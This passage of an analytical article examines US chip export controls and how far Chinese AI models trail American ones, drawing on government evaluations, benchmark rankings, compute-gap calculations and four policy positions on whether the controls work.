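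A badly configured server can also make a published model look worse than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Zhipu's published results. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the latest government evaluation of a Kimi model, covers only hacking and does not estimate how many months K3 trails American models. K3 did much worse than the best American models but clearly better than GLM-5.2, which was a month older. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The institutes had to base K3's overall hacking score on a single test of 41 tasks because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

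K3 looked much stronger in public rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of website programming. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi guessed that the gap was six months and expected K3 to do better on tests than in practical work.

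K3's ranking over the next two months fits the longer estimate better. It fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies passed it so quickly that they were probably already far along in developing better models when it came out.

Percentage gaps are even less stable than gaps in months. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a difference of 28%. Tom's Hardware notes that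 Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the difference between 3% and 28% does not show that the gap grew that much in eight weeks.

The gap in hacking may have widened again after the summer. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. But the two organisations use different tests, and Epoch AI's figure falls within AISI's range. Epoch AI also found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a task that developers are unlikely to have tuned their models for.

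### How long a gap the chip shortage would predict

A shortage of compute can be converted into months. The following calculation is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, and that a developer has a tenth as much as the leader. The developer's lag is the time, t, in which the leader's compute grows tenfold:

- 5^t = 10
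- t = log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1 ÷ 0.699 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

This assumes that the follower uses the methods the leader had 17 months ago, but it can use many of today's. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as an estimate cited by Barnett suggests, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3). A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the chips is then log 10 ÷ log 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about 10 months.

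| Shortage of training compute | Lag with outdated methods | Lag with current methods |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 8 months | 5 months |
| Fivefold | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 17 months | 10 months |
| Twentyfold | 22 months | 13 months |

American companies keep some methods secret, so the true figure probably lies between those in the last two columns. By either column's figure, a tenfold shortage would produce a longer gap than most tests have found.

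It is reasonable to assume that some Chinese developers have about a tenth as much compute as their US rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Yet K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index.

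### Why the measured gap is shorter

Methods that improve threefold a year would explain only a 1.7-fold saving over those six months. Something else has to account for the remaining factor of almost seven between K2.5 and GPT-5, unless the estimate for GPT-5 is far too high.

Distillation is the most likely reason the gap is smaller than the compute shortage would predict. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it lets a developer come close to frontier models' general abilities with several times less compute, with larger reductions in narrow fields. With current methods, the seven-month gap in the table corresponds to a fivefold compute shortage. If the true shortage is tenfold, distillation would have to make up only the remaining factor of two, or a factor of about four if the gap is four months.

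Chinese developers also learn from what American ones show to be possible. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several others followed within months. A developer that mostly copies would trail by several months even with as much compute as OpenAI, because it has to work out what the leader did and then run its own training, which Epoch AI supposes takes about three months. The measured gap could therefore come largely from this delay, in which case more chips would shorten it only if Chinese developers used them to find new methods of their own.

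The shortage may also be smaller than tenfold for training frontier models. Some Chinese developers have had access to Nvidia's latest chips through smuggling and rental, and a final training run needs only a small part of the national stock. The 3,000 Blackwells that DePue estimated for V4-Pro provide less than 1% of the combined performance of the chips available to Chinese developers. DeepSeek could probably have trained a larger model if it had been willing to pay for one and take chips away from other work.

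If developers tune their models to public tests, the scores overstate the models' ability, which explains some of the remaining surprising efficiency. Results on CAISI's private programming test suggest this effect is substantial, but even with that test included, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 only six months behind overall.

### The missing comparison

No one can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls, so the controls' effect cannot be measured directly. Comparing the gap before and after October 2022 does not solve this problem because, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, ChatGPT appeared a month after the first controls and changed what every developer was trying to build.

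The controls took effect gradually, and stockpiled chips and chips rented abroad weakened their effect until late 2026. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in January 2025, on H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. V3's success is therefore a poor test of the stricter rules that followed.

Money is another likely cause of the gap. Private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). That ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state funds and much of what large companies spend from their own profits. Rhodium's figures for infrastructure spending in 2026 show a ratio of less than six.

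Comparing developers with equal budgets, to remove the effect of money, would also remove part of the effect of the controls, because the controls themselves reduce investment. Tencent spent less in 2025 because it could not get enough chips, and investors may put less into companies that cannot buy hardware.

Epoch AI notes that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some may stay because American companies have more chips.

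Mistral offers a rough comparison, since France faces no such controls. The company could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, yet its Large 4 was only about as good at programming as the best Chinese open models. Unrestricted access to chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier. But Mistral is much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, so its results do not show what those two would have done with the same access.

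### Signs that the controls had an effect

Chinese executives, including Alibaba's Eddie Wu and Tencent's Martin Lau, have complained about their limited access to chips. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap with the United States "is actually widening", as quoted by Epoch AI.

Executives can blame a late product on a shortage, and Tang may have wanted more government support. But companies seeking customers and investors have little reason to exaggerate how far behind they are. H200 prices in mainland China also tripled, which supports the executives' statements.

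The reported delays to Zhipu's releases come closest to direct evidence of slower progress. They came within days of tighter limits on rentals, which reduced the company's compute. The report does not say how long the delays were or which models they affected. Zhipu had earlier held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities, so a lack of chips is not its only reason for delaying releases.

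High prices show that the controls made chips scarcer in China. Scarcity slows frontier models only if it makes developers run fewer experiments or smaller training runs, and if the experiments and larger runs they gave up would have led to better models. Both seem likely, given how much compute American developers devote to experiments, but nobody has published records of what a Chinese developer left undone for lack of chips.

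### Signs that they had little effect

After four years of controls, Chinese models are no further behind than they were on average, and on AISI's hacking tests they narrowed the gap between 2025 and mid-2026. They have also become more useful in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The claim about R1 is surely too strong, but the newer models are more useful.

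A steady capability gap is weak evidence about the controls' effect. American developers' compute grew very quickly over the same years, so Chinese developers had to improve just as fast to stay the same distance behind. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap held steady because the compute gap changed little. Without the controls, the capability gap might have closed, or it might have stayed the same if its length depends on how long it takes to copy American models.

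The Blackwell patterns in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group weaken the claim that US rules keep the best chips from Chinese developers. They also suggest that these chips matter, because the companies would have had less reason to accept higher prices or legal risks if Huawei's accelerators had been nearly as good for training.

China has also invested heavily in its own chips, partly because of the controls, but this has not yet made up for the missing imports. Huawei's output in 2026 is expected to be about 4% of Nvidia's.

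### Effects on serving users

Inference needs more chips as the number of users grows, so the controls should limit how widely Chinese models are used more than how good the best one is. Some signs of this have appeared, such as Zhipu's search for partners to share computing power.

Chinese models' low prices seem to be evidence against a severe chip shortage, which would normally make a service expensive. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But prices can stay low even during a shortage. DeepSeek's models need little compute per token, and other Chinese developers accept thin margins in a price war. A company short of chips can also limit how much each customer uses instead of charging more.

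Kimi K3 is a more revealing case because it competes with the best American models on quality. It cost an average of $0.95 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 gets its test scores at maximum effort, where it generates far more tokens than its rivals typically do on similar tests. A Chinese developer can come close to the frontier by using more compute on each answer, but it then needs many more chips to offer that quality to millions of people.

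A shortage of inference chips can also reduce future capability, both by lowering revenue and by slowing research. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers can run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. In April 2026 it judged this advantage perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to matter more within a few years. If so, the gap could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

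Limiting how widely Chinese developers can serve their models does little to contain dangerous abilities that need only a few chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A small group of attackers could afford that no matter how scarce chips were in China.

### Four positions on the controls

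Those who think **the controls work** judge them by whether the United States has stayed ahead. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese companies have engineers, electricity and large home markets, and their executives say chips are what they lack. The companies keep up partly by learning from American models, which works only while those models are ahead. Even a lead of a few months is useful. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. However, American developers were already ahead and better funded, so they might have kept a similar lead without any controls.

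On the second view, **the controls work, but developers can partly get around them**. Chinese developers can still smuggle Blackwells and rent a third of the compute they use for frontier training, so this view predicts that enforcing the rules would lengthen the measured gap. The November 2026 rule on rentals is a chance to test that prediction. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could reach nine months. A wider gap in 2027 would not prove this view, because American companies have been making distillation harder at the same time. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. If most of the gap comes from the time it takes to copy American models, preventing smuggling and rentals would change it less than this view predicts.

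Critics who say **the controls backfire** can accept that China has less compute today because of them, but worry about what it builds in response. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted towards compressing models and making inference cheaper, relative to American researchers. Huawei gained customers from Nvidia, and developers around the world now build on Chinese open models. Over a decade, the United States could lose influence over Chinese developers and market share. This argument depends on the controls having caused these changes, which Jin and colleagues do not claim to have shown. It also depends on China's efficiency gains outweighing its loss of chips, even though American developers can read the same published methods.

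The fourth position is that **it is too early to tell**. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can gather enough chips for a leading training run. Harithas thinks China could do this for runs of about 100,000 chips by combining smuggled, modified and domestic ones. He expects the approach to fail around 2030, when a single run may need millions. Models released in 2026 were also trained on chips that companies obtained months or years earlier, so the end of large rentals will mainly affect models released in 2027 and later.

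That is a fair description of the delays, but it can be used to explain away almost any result. Supporters of the controls could point to future training runs each time a strong Chinese model appeared, and opponents could likewise point to future Chinese factories. Harithas's version is easier to test than most because he predicts that the gap will grow as the largest training runs do. If American developers train on a million chips and Chinese models are still six months behind a year later, his argument will have failed.
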